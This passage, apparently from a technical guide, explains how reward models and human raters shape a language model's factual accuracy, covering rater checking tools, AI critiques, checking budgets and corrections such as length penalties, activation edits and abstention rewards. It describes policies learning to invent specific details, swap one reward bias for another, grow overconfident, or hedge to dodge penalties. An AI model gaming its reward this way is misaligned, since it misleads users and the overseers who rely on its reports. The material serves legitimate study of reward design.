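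The clause that gives no credit for unconfirmed details is the riskiest, because its value depends on how often those details are true. If 30 per cent are true, it mostly withholds credit from false details. If 90 per cent are true, it withholds credit from nine true details for every false one, and the model may learn to omit details about obscure subjects even when it would get them right. The developer can estimate the percentage by having experts check a sample of the details marked "unconfirmed", and can drop the clause for subjects where most are true.

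The two clauses about doubt have a different weakness that better wording can't fix, because what raters can look up differs from what the model knows. The model's training data may not include a fact that is on the town's website, and the model may have reliably learned a fact that the rater can't find. Raters can judge whether a hedge makes clear what it covers, but not whether it was warranted.

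## Giving raters the means to check

A rater could follow all of those instructions and still not learn who designed the library, because the architect's name appears only in a paper archive. Developers can offer raters a search engine, more time, colleagues with relevant expertise, answers with sources, or an AI assistant. In the main example, inventing a detail earned more reward than hedging until raters caught 55 per cent of false details. Some of these resources raise the detection rate towards that figure, while others mostly save time. An AI assistant can also add false alarms.

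### Search, time and expertise

Raters still make many mistakes when they can search. The Google DeepMind raters described earlier could search and spent over two minutes on each sentence, yet a quarter of their judgements were wrong. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, suggests that one reason is that judging accuracy often takes expertise, even with a search engine. For example, a rater who finds an old planning notice with Whitlock's name on it has to know whether such notices name the architect or the builder.

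Much more time doesn't guarantee thorough checking either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed ChatGPT's code after other contractors had planted subtle bugs in it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Language models still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

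The researchers think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They rank gaps in the reviewers' knowledge second, for instance about particular software libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs third. If they are right, asking for a verdict on every claim might help more than allowing another 20 minutes. But the study didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell from it how many bugs the reviewers would have caught in ten minutes.

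### A protocol that requires searching

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how checking tools affect a reward model. Language models first wrote notes on each preference pair, covering the task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then used the notes to choose the better answer. They had to use a search engine whenever a task involved fact-checking. They could also consult AI assistants, but they were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model.

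Annotators started with the objective pairs. To save them time, a language model had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect, though the annotators still read the answers. They discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. A comparison of S with H might well be discarded for this reason, just as it might have been under OpenAI's advice to skip unfamiliar subjects.

To see which parts of the protocol mattered, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions. They then trained a reward model on each set combined with their original data.

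| Training data | Average score on reward-model benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| With pairs judged from the text alone | 71.4 |
| With pairs judged using the notes | 72.1 |
| With pairs judged under the full protocol | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from judging the text alone could come from the choice of pairs. The extra 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to explain that way. However, the protocol introduced search, AI assistants and detailed guidelines together, and the benchmarks also cover mathematics, coding and safety. The result shows that better checking conditions can improve a reward model, but it doesn't measure how many more factual errors the annotators caught.

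Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified pairs by several methods. On objective pairs, language models alone matched the verified labels 75 per cent of the time, people without AI tools 81 per cent, and a combination of models, human curation and similar human-labelled examples 93 per cent. The comparison favours methods that use AI, because the people who made the verified labels also had AI tools. If an annotator accepted a model's wrong verdict, another method that repeated the mistake would count as correct.

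Careful checking doesn't seem to have trained the reward models to reward expressions of doubt. The two Skywork-Qwen models in Fein and colleagues' tests appear to belong to this series, and both usually scored a wrong answer lower when it was hedged. Annotators who know which of two answers is correct have no reason to reward a hedge unless the data include pairs in which the hedged answer should win.

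### Sources attached to the answer

Developers can also have the model supply its sources. Nakano and colleagues trained a model that collected passages from web pages as it browsed, and they showed raters these passages beside its answers. The researchers call this crucial because raters would otherwise have to do difficult and subjective research of their own. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons.

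The reward model also received the passages. A reward model can learn to check whether the architect in a quoted passage matches the one in the answer, even with no other information about Ellerby Cross.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) went further by requiring their model, GopherCite, to quote its source word for word. Before choosing between answers, raters decided whether each one was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. To count as support, the quotation had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". The researchers took training data only from raters whose choices had agreed with their own on 85 per cent of a test set.

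GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported for 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined the third of questions whose answers its reward model scored lowest, the figures for the rest rose to 90 and 80 per cent. A reward model trained on judgements of support can therefore help determine when a system should decline to answer, which ordinary preference training often discourages.

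A supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues found that their model could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Nakano and colleagues tested their best model on questions written to invite common misconceptions. A quarter of its answers were false, and 54 per cent were both true and informative. GPT-3 without browsing did worse.

Suppose answer S came with a genuine quotation from a local newspaper: "Mr A. J. Whitlock presented his plans for the new library." A careful rater would notice that this doesn't show the town used his plans. But if the newspaper had mistakenly written "the new library, designed by Mr A. J. Whitlock", the quotation would support a false answer, and the rater would need a second source to find the mistake.

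Attached sources may speed up checking more than they improve its accuracy. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people to check summaries of basketball games, some with a planted wrong number, against tables of statistics. In half of the summaries each person saw, hovering over a number showed the table entry it came from.

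People were equally likely to find the errors with and without these links. With the links, they worked 20 per cent faster, felt 5 per cent more confident and found the task 14 per cent easier. Each person judged only four summaries, so the experiment could have missed a difference in accuracy of up to about 12 percentage points. The extra confidence is a slight concern, since it came with no measured gain in accuracy. But a developer could use the time saved to have more claims checked.

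### Automatic fact-checkers

AI judges can do the searching too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) describes a tool based on SAFE, a fact-checking method from Wei et al. (2024). The tool splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, and searches the web. A language model then decides whether the results support each claim. The judge sees the findings for both answers before choosing between them.

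For the test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer in each pair. Three non-expert annotators also judged every pair.

| Judge | Chose the answer without planted errors |
|---|---|
| People, leaving out ties | 77% |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% |
| The same, with the fact-checker | 81% |
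| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% |
| The same, with the fact-checker | 80% |

People declared a tie 18 per cent of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives them a score of 72 per cent, so the planted errors determined about 44 per cent of their choices. That is much better than Wu and Aji's crowd workers did, perhaps because the two answers in each pair were similar in length and style, which left fewer other differences to judge by.

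The fact-checker greatly improved a poorly prompted judge but barely helped a well-prompted one. The detailed prompt, which told GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing the other two, raised its accuracy by 15 points without any searching. Adding the fact-checker then raised it by only 2 points, which amounts to two pairs. A developer should therefore try a better prompt before paying for searches, at least for well-known subjects such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which one of the questions was about. Writing its own answer wouldn't help a judge with a subject it has no information about, such as Ellerby Cross.

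Findeis and colleagues also let GPT-4o use a search engine and run code without the fixed sequence of steps. Its accuracy didn't notably improve on any of four datasets, and with the detailed prompt it often failed to return a usable verdict. As with Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, access to a search engine wasn't enough to make it check thoroughly.

According to Findeis and colleagues, Wei et al. also found that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert people. The strength of such a comparison depends on how the researchers settle disagreements. If they treat the human labels as the truth, SAFE can never score higher than the people. Someone therefore has to recheck the disputed claims with more time and better sources than the people or SAFE had, preferably without knowing which verdict came from SAFE. Rechecking some of the undisputed claims is also worthwhile, because a person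 and a search tool can both rely on the same mistaken web page.

### Model-written critiques

A critique lists possible problems in an answer, each attached to the words it concerns. It helps the rater but leaves the choice to them. McAleese and colleagues used human ratings of earlier critiques to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Most of the training data came from code in which contractors had planted bugs. The contractors had to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which excluded the easiest bugs.

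Critiques with more comments caught more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and invented problems. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They also contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques, but still more than unaided people's reviews.

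That division of labour may work less well for facts. A reviewer can run a program to see whether a reported bug is real, but a rater may have no quick way to check a critique's claim that Whitlock was a naval engineer who never designed a building.

The researchers tried CriticGPT on answers from general ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6 per cent of answers first rated flawless.

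The 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse already, and some reviewers may have believed a false complaint. The figure therefore doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. Giving the flagged answers to another group without the critiques would show how much of the difference came from reviewing only flagged answers.

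McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted ratings. They assume that catching more bugs will lead to a better policy, but warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases, which could make training worse.

### What a checking budget buys

At two minutes per claim, an answer with 20 checkable claims takes 40 minutes to check. That estimate isn't pessimistic, since the DeepMind raters averaged 2.4 minutes per sentence. The two answers in a preference pair usually overlap. If each has 20 claims and they share 14, there are 26 different claims to check.

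The rater can check all 26 claims, a random sample of them, or only the 12 that appear in just one answer. In Findeis and colleagues' pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer says the tower has nine storeys and the other says eight, but both say it was started in 1173 and completed in 1372. A rater checking only the differences would look up the number of storeys but not the two dates.

| What the rater checks | Time per pair | Chance of checking a false claim in one answer | Chance of checking a false claim in both |
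|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 claims | 52 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| A random 5 | 10 minutes | 19% | 19% |
| A random 12 | 24 minutes | 46% | 46% |
| The 12 differences | 24 minutes | 100% | 0% |
| The 12 differences and 2 random shared claims | 28 minutes | 100% | 14% |

If checking a false claim exposes it 80 per cent of the time, the random sample of five catches about 15 per cent of the false claims found in only one answer, while checking the differences catches 80 per cent. To reach the 55 per cent threshold, a rater sampling at random would have to check 18 of the 26 claims, which would take 36 minutes.

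In a hundred hours, raters could label 600 pairs with five random checks each, or 250 pairs with every difference checked. The larger dataset is worse for training. Five random checks catch the invented detail 15 per cent of the time. With the other numbers from the main example, the answer containing it then wins about 68 per cent of comparisons, so training on the 600 labels would teach the policy to invent details. Checking every difference raises the detection rate to 80 per cent and lowers the win rate to 39 per cent, so training on the 250 labels would teach the policy not to invent them.

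Hosking and colleagues' workers received £0.60 per pair and earned roughly £13 an hour. At £13 an hour, checking the differences costs £5.20 per pair and checking everything costs about £11.30. If attached sources speed up checking by 20 per cent, as the links did for basketball statistics, the cost of checking the differences falls to about £4.20.

A person or a model first has to identify the differences between two answers. Liu and colleagues came to think that having language models label these differences, and giving those pairs of answers priority, might have been more valuable than their own approach. They left this for future research because running the models on millions of pairs would have cost too much.

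This method misses false claims that both answers make. These may be common, since Huang and colleagues found that errors made with near certainty usually recur when a model answers again. But even if the rater found such an error, a preference label couldn't penalise it, because both answers contain it. To penalise it, the developer would have to replace one answer with a corrected or hedged version.

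Random sampling is better for measuring how often the policy's claims are false. Checking five claims from each of 600 pairs gives a better estimate than checking every claim from 115 pairs, because errors in the same answer tend to occur together. A sensible plan is therefore to check the differences in every pair, plus a few randomly chosen shared claims to monitor the overall error rate.

### How checking can go wrong

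Some claims have no source that a rater can find, such as a name recorded only in a paper archive. An automatic checker that sorts claims only into "supported" and "not supported" puts such a claim in the same category as a false one, even if it is true. The result also depends on where the checker looks. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims but at 0.82 for unsupported ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the wider web supports some claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

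To detect this problem with planted errors, a tester can include both true and false details that appear only in offline records. If raters flag the same share of each, the correction for guessing gives a detection rate of zero, whether that share is 70 per cent or 5 per cent. But in training, raters who flag 70 per cent discourage all obscure details, while those who flag 5 per cent reward inventing them. The tester should therefore report the flagging rates for both true and false details, and count details marked "unconfirmed" separately from those marked false.

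Raters who treat every unconfirmed detail as false will penalise a model for stating obscure facts correctly. With the win rates in the main example, a hedge beats a true detail more than half the time once raters wrongly flag more than 38 per cent of true details. A model that had learned Edith Marlowe's name would then get more reward for omitting it. An average over all subjects can hide this problem, so the test needs correct answers about obscure subjects as well as famous ones. If raters flag 10 per cent of true details about famous buildings and 50 per cent about small-town libraries, their overall false-alarm rate may look acceptable while the policy learns to leave out true details about small towns.

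Raters may also defer to an AI critique that sounds confident. To test for this, the developer can show raters answers with planted errors, along with critiques that either identify or miss those errors, and some correct answers with critiques that contain a false complaint. Other raters see the same answers without critiques. If raters are deferring, those who see critiques will flag more correct answers when the critique objects to them, and miss more errors when the critique misses them, than those who don't.

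Suppose raters working alone flag 40 per cent of planted errors and 15 per cent of correct answers. The critic finds 60 per cent of the errors. Raters then flag 70 per cent of the errors it finds, but only 25 per cent of those it misses. The critic also objects to a quarter of the correct answers. Raters flag three-quarters of these and, as before, 15 per cent of the rest.

Overall, raters with the critic flag 52 per cent of the errors, up from 40, but they also flag 30 per cent of the correct answers, up from 15. After the correction for guessing, the detection rate rises only from 29 to 31 per cent. In that case, before paying for more critiques, it would be worth testing whether raters do better when the critic has to cite a source for each objection, or when its comments are hidden until the rater has recorded a first judgement.

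## Correcting the reward after the labels are collected

Better checking improves new labels, but a developer may already have a reward model trained on old ones and no budget to collect more. The developer can then correct the model's scores instead of the labels. This is cheaper than careful rating, but the policy may develop a new fault in place of the old one that the usual tests don't detect.

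### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction deducts a fixed amount for every token in the answer. Lamparth and colleagues write it as

$$r_{\text{new}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \frac{n}{100}$$

where n is the number of tokens in answer y and λ (lambda) is the price of 100 tokens. With λ at 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points and an answer of 150 loses 12. The longer answer therefore needs an original score more than 4 points higher to stay ahead.

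The length penalty deducts the same amount per token for padding, useful detail and hedges. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, so adding it lowers the score by about 0.72 points at this setting, on top of anything the reward model already deducts for doubt. In the library example, the penalty would probably favour the wrong answer, S, because it has 14 words and H has 17. H is longer because saying that you don't know the architect takes more words than making up a name. The penalty also doesn't correct the advantage S gets from being specific.

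A developer should also check that the reward model has the bias before correcting for it. Several newer reward models already score verbose correct solutions too low, and a length penalty would make that worse.

### Removing a direction from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal workings. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, called its activations. They looked for the direction in which these numbers move when an answer contains a hedge. To find it, they ran the reward model on the hedged and plain copies from their matched test and subtracted the average activations for one version from the average for the other. This step doesn't require labeling the answers as right or wrong.

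They then remove that direction from the activations of every answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here h is the list of activations, p is the hedge direction scaled to length one, and p · h measures how far the activations extend along p. The strength α (alpha) sets how much of that component to remove. Suppose a hedge moves the activations 3 units along p and each unit lowers the score by 0.5, for a penalty of 1.5 points. Setting α to 0.5 halves the penalty to 0.75, and setting it to 1 removes it. Setting it to 1.5 overcorrects, so the hedge raises the score by 0.75 points.

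With α at 1, all five reward models penalised hedges less. After the edit, a reward model still scored plain answers above hedged ones if it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, but scored the hedged version higher if it had ranked them the wrong way round. This is close to the order that Fein and colleagues wanted, but it depends on the reward model having some relevant information. It has none about Ellerby Cross, so although the edit would stop "I'm not sure" from lowering the score, S could still win by naming an architect.

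Fein and colleagues made a similar edit for stated confidence. The table shows how the edit changed the correlation between which confidence label a reward model preferred and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
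| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Fully removing the confidence direction more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. In those two models, the direction probably also carried information about whether the answer was right. A developer therefore has to choose how much of the direction to remove for each reward model separately, using questions with known answers, and then test the choice on different questions.

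The edits had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1 per cent both before and after the hedge edit, and 69.3 per cent after the length edit. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate how much doubt was expressed in benchmark answers on which the original and edited models disagreed. The answers the edited models preferred expressed significantly more doubt. So the edit's effect extends beyond one stock phrase to ordinary answers, though the test doesn't show whether the extra doubt was justified.

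For length, Fein and colleagues ran a test closer to training, generating 64 solutions to each school mathematics problem and keeping the one with the highest score. After the edit, the kept solution was correct 62.8 per cent of the time, up from 62.1 per cent, and length had almost no correlation with the score. The same technique failed on sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing some other loss.

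*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the layer of a reward model that converts activations into a score. It prepares edits for several features, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, and then chooses which to apply to each new set of answers. On human votes selected so that style favoured the losing answer, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent, a large gain but only to about the level of guessing. The edits seem to have removed much of the influence of style without giving the reward models a better basis for choosing.

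The researchers also trained two small policies with both the original reward model and an edited one. The edit shortened answers from 331 to 285 words for Qwen3-4B and from 318 to 291 for Llama-3.2-3B. An AI judge found less sycophancy in both, with quality slightly higher for Qwen and unchanged for Llama. The results are encouraging, and testing on trained policies is the right approach. However, the main comparison leaves out the policies' stated confidence and factual accuracy, which went wrong when Lamparth and colleagues corrected for length.

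### Making confidence pay only for good answers

Leng and colleagues developed two corrections for reward models that favour high confidence scores on any answer. One, called PPO-M, gives an existing reward model some further training. The researchers take a preference pair and append a high confidence score to one copy of each answer and a low score to another. They then minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen, high}) - r(\text{chosen, low})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(\text{rejected, low}) - r(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

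where σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry model that converts a gap in score into a probability. The loss is small when high confidence raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one.

After this training, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture preferred the high-confidence version of 64 per cent of chosen answers, down from 97 per cent, and 38 per cent of rejected answers, down from 94 per cent. When the chosen answer had a low confidence score and the rejected answer had a high one, the model ranked the chosen answer first 69 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent. Its accuracy on unaltered answers hardly changed.

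The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is. During training, the developer removes the confidence score from the policy's answer, scores the rest, and compares the result with a running average of recent rewards. With the researchers' settings, the final reward simplifies to

$$r_{\text{new}} = m + 2s\,(r - m)$$

where r is the reward for the answer alone, m is the running average, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence works like a stake in a bet. If the average is 2, an answer worth 3 earns 3.8 when the policy states 90 per cent confidence and 2.2 when it states 10 per cent. An answer worth 1 earns 0.2 and 1.8.

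The formula is flawed as a way of teaching calibration because the reward is linear in s. A policy maximizes its expected reward by claiming complete confidence when the expected quality of its answer is even slightly above average, and no confidence when it is slightly below. It therefore has no incentive to state 70 per cent confidence when it is right 70 per cent of the time. A penalty equal to the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) would create that incentive, but the developer would have to know which answers were right.

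Neither method needs such labels, which Leng and colleagues present as an advantage. The drawback is that "good" then means preferred by raters or by the reward model. If the reward model scores S above average, PPO-C rewards the policy more for being certain about Whitlock. The running average also combines scores from different prompts, although preference labels determine only the score differences between answers to the same prompt.

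Even so, both methods reduced overconfidence. The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it reasoned before answering. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the confidence stated in a group of answers and the share that were right. Accuracy is in brackets.

| Questions | Ordinary training | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26 (74%) | 19 (77%) | 15 (76%) |
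| Science (SciQ) | 9 (88%) | 4 (88%) | 2 (87%) |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 18 (74%) | 16 (73%) | 12 (72%) |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 47 (41%) | 43 (44%) | 33 (47%) |
| Counting objects | 37 (63%) | 29 (70%) | 25 (70%) |
| Professional knowledge | 43 (46%) | 43 (44%) | 38 (44%) |

The calibration errors remain large where the model is often wrong. The error can also fall without stated confidence getting any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures that separation as the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5. PPO-C raised the AUC on three of the six sets and lowered it on the other three. On TruthfulQA it fell from 0.59 to 0.52 even though the calibration error improved by 14 points, so much of that improvement must have come from lower stated confidence overall.

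Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M terms to direct preference optimisation, using Mistral-7B. On TruthfulQA, the calibration error fell from 33 to 18 points, but ordinary preference training on the same extra data lowered it to 22. On school mathematics, the new terms accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

### A shorter but more overconfident model

Lamparth and colleagues tested the length penalty in full reinforcement learning, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the largest penalty (λ = 8).

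| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

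Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length, confidence and other surface features tend to occur together, and each can increase the reward. When a correction penalizes one of them, training pushes the policy towards another. The researchers expected a length penalty to increase confidence because it discourages hedging.

The rise in stated confidence was small, though. Most of the new overconfidence came from a 15-point fall in accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish why accuracy fell. Shorter answers may have left less room to work towards the right name, which would matter less on a test that asks for a letter.

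The result comes from one small policy and one reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B. That model already tended to give verbose solutions lower scores, so it may have been poorly suited to a further length penalty. A milder correction to a reward model with a strong length bias might do less harm. But the penalty does seem to have caused the shifts in confidence and accuracy, because neither moved in the runs without it.

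### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the problem

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed collection of answers. They might check that length no longer correlates with the score and that the reward model still ranks the better answers first. These checks cover only the answers in that collection. Training then changes which answers the policy writes, and the change depends partly on which answers the policy was likely to write at the start.

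The library question could get three answers: a long honest one, a short honest one, and a short one that names Whitlock. If the reward model scores them equally and a length penalty then puts both short answers 1 point ahead, the best policy with β at 0.5 multiplies the odds of each short answer against the long one by about 7.4. The penalty might change two starting policies as follows.

| Answer | Policy A before | Policy A after | Policy B before | Policy B after |
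|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and honest | 80% | 35% | 80% | 35% |
| Short and honest | 18% | 58% | 2% | 6% |
| Short and invented | 2% | 6% | 18% | 58% |

Both policies' answers get shorter by the same amount. Policy A mostly learns to be concise, while policy B mostly learns to name Whitlock. The reward model is the same in both cases, so any test of its scores on a fixed set of answers gives the same results.

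Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The correction succeeds in the first, succeeds but shifts a second bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth, making the answers worse. A tester cannot tell the four cases apart using any score computed from the fixed set, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it. Adding features to the test doesn't help if the answers stay the same.

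They also found the problem in a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length with a smooth curve and subtracts the estimate. Across all the answers to a set of general prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what a policy chooses between, all four modern reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction. For one of them, the accuracy of the highest-scoring solution fell by 3.6 points.

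### What to test instead

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the correction on answers that it leads a policy to produce. In practice, that means four steps:

1. **Run the corrected reward against a policy.** A short reinforcement learning run is best. A cheaper option is to draw many answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score.
2. **Track length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.** Compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward, so that changes due to training itself don't count against the correction.
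3. **Report the size of the scores before and after.** A correction can shrink or stretch every gap between answers without changing their order, which has the same effect as changing β.
4. **Repeat the test with a second starting policy from a different model family.** Policies A and B show why one isn't enough.

Sycophancy is on the list partly because it is linked to shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described personal conflicts and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs.

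For invented detail, it makes sense to add the numbers of false claims, hedges and refusals to the list, because a policy could also respond by becoming vague. The test need not be large, since about 170 quiz questions per policy would give a developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 56 to 41 per cent. If the test finds no problem, that result applies only to the features the developer measured.

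Such tests are still rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of corrections. None reported enough to show that the method had removed one bias without shifting another, and none measured the resulting policy's confidence.

### Paying for truth and for abstaining

All the corrections so far start from what raters preferred. With an answer key, a developer can reward truth directly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. (This λ is the price of an error and has nothing to do with length.) This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with the penalty set directly, so a policy with probability p of being right should answer when

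$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The policy should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right if λ is 1, and more than 80 per cent likely if λ is 4.

| Chance of being right | Average reward, λ = 1 | Average reward, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.5 |

A developer who adds this reward to an ordinary preference reward has to make it large enough to outweigh the raters' preference. In the main example, raters' choices put S 0.66 ahead of H. If guesses are right 30 per cent of the time, a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward for S by only 0.4, so S, which invents the architect, still scores higher than H. A penalty of 4 lowers it by 2.5, which puts H well ahead.

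Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model answered almost everything and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. With the penalty, λ, set to 1, it was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, and it abstained more often on hard puzzles (about 60 per cent) than on easy ones (about 10 per cent).

On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B gave wrong answers 11.4 per cent of the time without a penalty and 6.25 per cent with a penalty of λ = 1, while the share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. Raising λ to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75 per cent, but the model then abstained on 34 per cent of problems. The increase from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for every error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good.

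A very high penalty can stop the policy from learning. With λ at 20, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything. With λ at 10, its abstention rate on easy puzzles reached 97 per cent early in training before falling to 10 per cent. A likely reason is that a policy that is still bad at the puzzles loses so much by trying that it stops before it can improve. Starting with a low penalty and raising it later might avoid this.

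Stating the penalty in the prompt did not work as a substitute for training. The researchers told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, whatever the penalty. Newer models may respond better, but developers shouldn't assume they will.

### When raters stand in for the answer key

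Few questions come with an answer key, so in practice the truth score would often come from raters or an automatic checker that misses some errors. If a false answer goes unnoticed, it earns the full point for a correct one. With the detection rate d and the chance q that the specific is true, answering earns

$$1 - (1 + \lambda)(1 - q)\,d$$

on average, provided that raters never flag a true answer. When 30 per cent of guesses are right, raters have to catch 71 per cent of the false ones to make abstaining the better choice with λ at 1, but only 29 per cent with λ at 4. A larger penalty can therefore make up for some missed errors, which pairwise choices don't allow.

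A larger penalty λ also makes false alarms more harmful. If raters wrongly flag 15 per cent of true answers, a policy that always answers correctly earns an average of 0.85 − 0.15λ. Once λ exceeds about 5.7, the policy would earn more by answering "I don't know" every time. Before setting the penalty, the developer needs to measure how often raters flag true answers and how often they miss false ones.

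### Reward models that score the unfamiliar low

Longer answers need a score for each claim. Kang and colleagues scored biographies by adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one, so including a claim raises the expected score only when it is more than 60 per cent likely to be true. They used reward models to predict these scores because checking every answer during training was too slow and expensive.

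Kang and colleagues argue that when a reward model can't verify a claim, scoring it too high does more harm than scoring it too low. High scores for false claims reward the policy for inventing them, while a low score for a true but obscure claim only leads it to leave out something useful. They therefore built what they call a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to unfamiliar material.

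To build such a reward model, the developer trains a language model to write the required kind of text and has a fact-checker score its answers. The developer then trains the reward model on those scores, starting from the same pre-trained model as the language model. Because the two models share gaps in knowledge, the reward model learns that unfamiliar claims usually score badly.

The conservative reward model, which was trained on Llama 2's own text, did much better than the one trained on text from GPT-3.5. Policies trained with the two reward models produced about the same number of true claims, but the conservative one led to far fewer false claims. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the starting policy invented a yellow dog and his owner, a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring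 puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

The experiment is from 2024 and used a small model, but the method doesn't depend on either. It does need accurate labels for the writer's answers. If raters miss most of the false claims, unfamiliar material will still get high scores.

### When hedging earns the reward

A policy that loses points for false claims in image captions can write that an awning is "possibly" red, or that it is "red or orange", and so avoid an explicit error. The method in *ClaimDiff-RL* counters this in two ways. The AI judge marks a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite statement, and the limit on hedges mentioned earlier reduces the reward R by this formula:

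$$R_{\text{new}} = R \cdot \exp\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here n_amb is the number of ambiguous phrases in the caption, n_free is the number allowed for a caption of that length, and c sets the severity.

The judge's check is more useful for calibration than the formula, because it tests whether the doubt was justified, while the formula only counts phrases. Even the judge's check would be inadequate for the library question, since a fact can be easy to look up and still be unknown to the policy.

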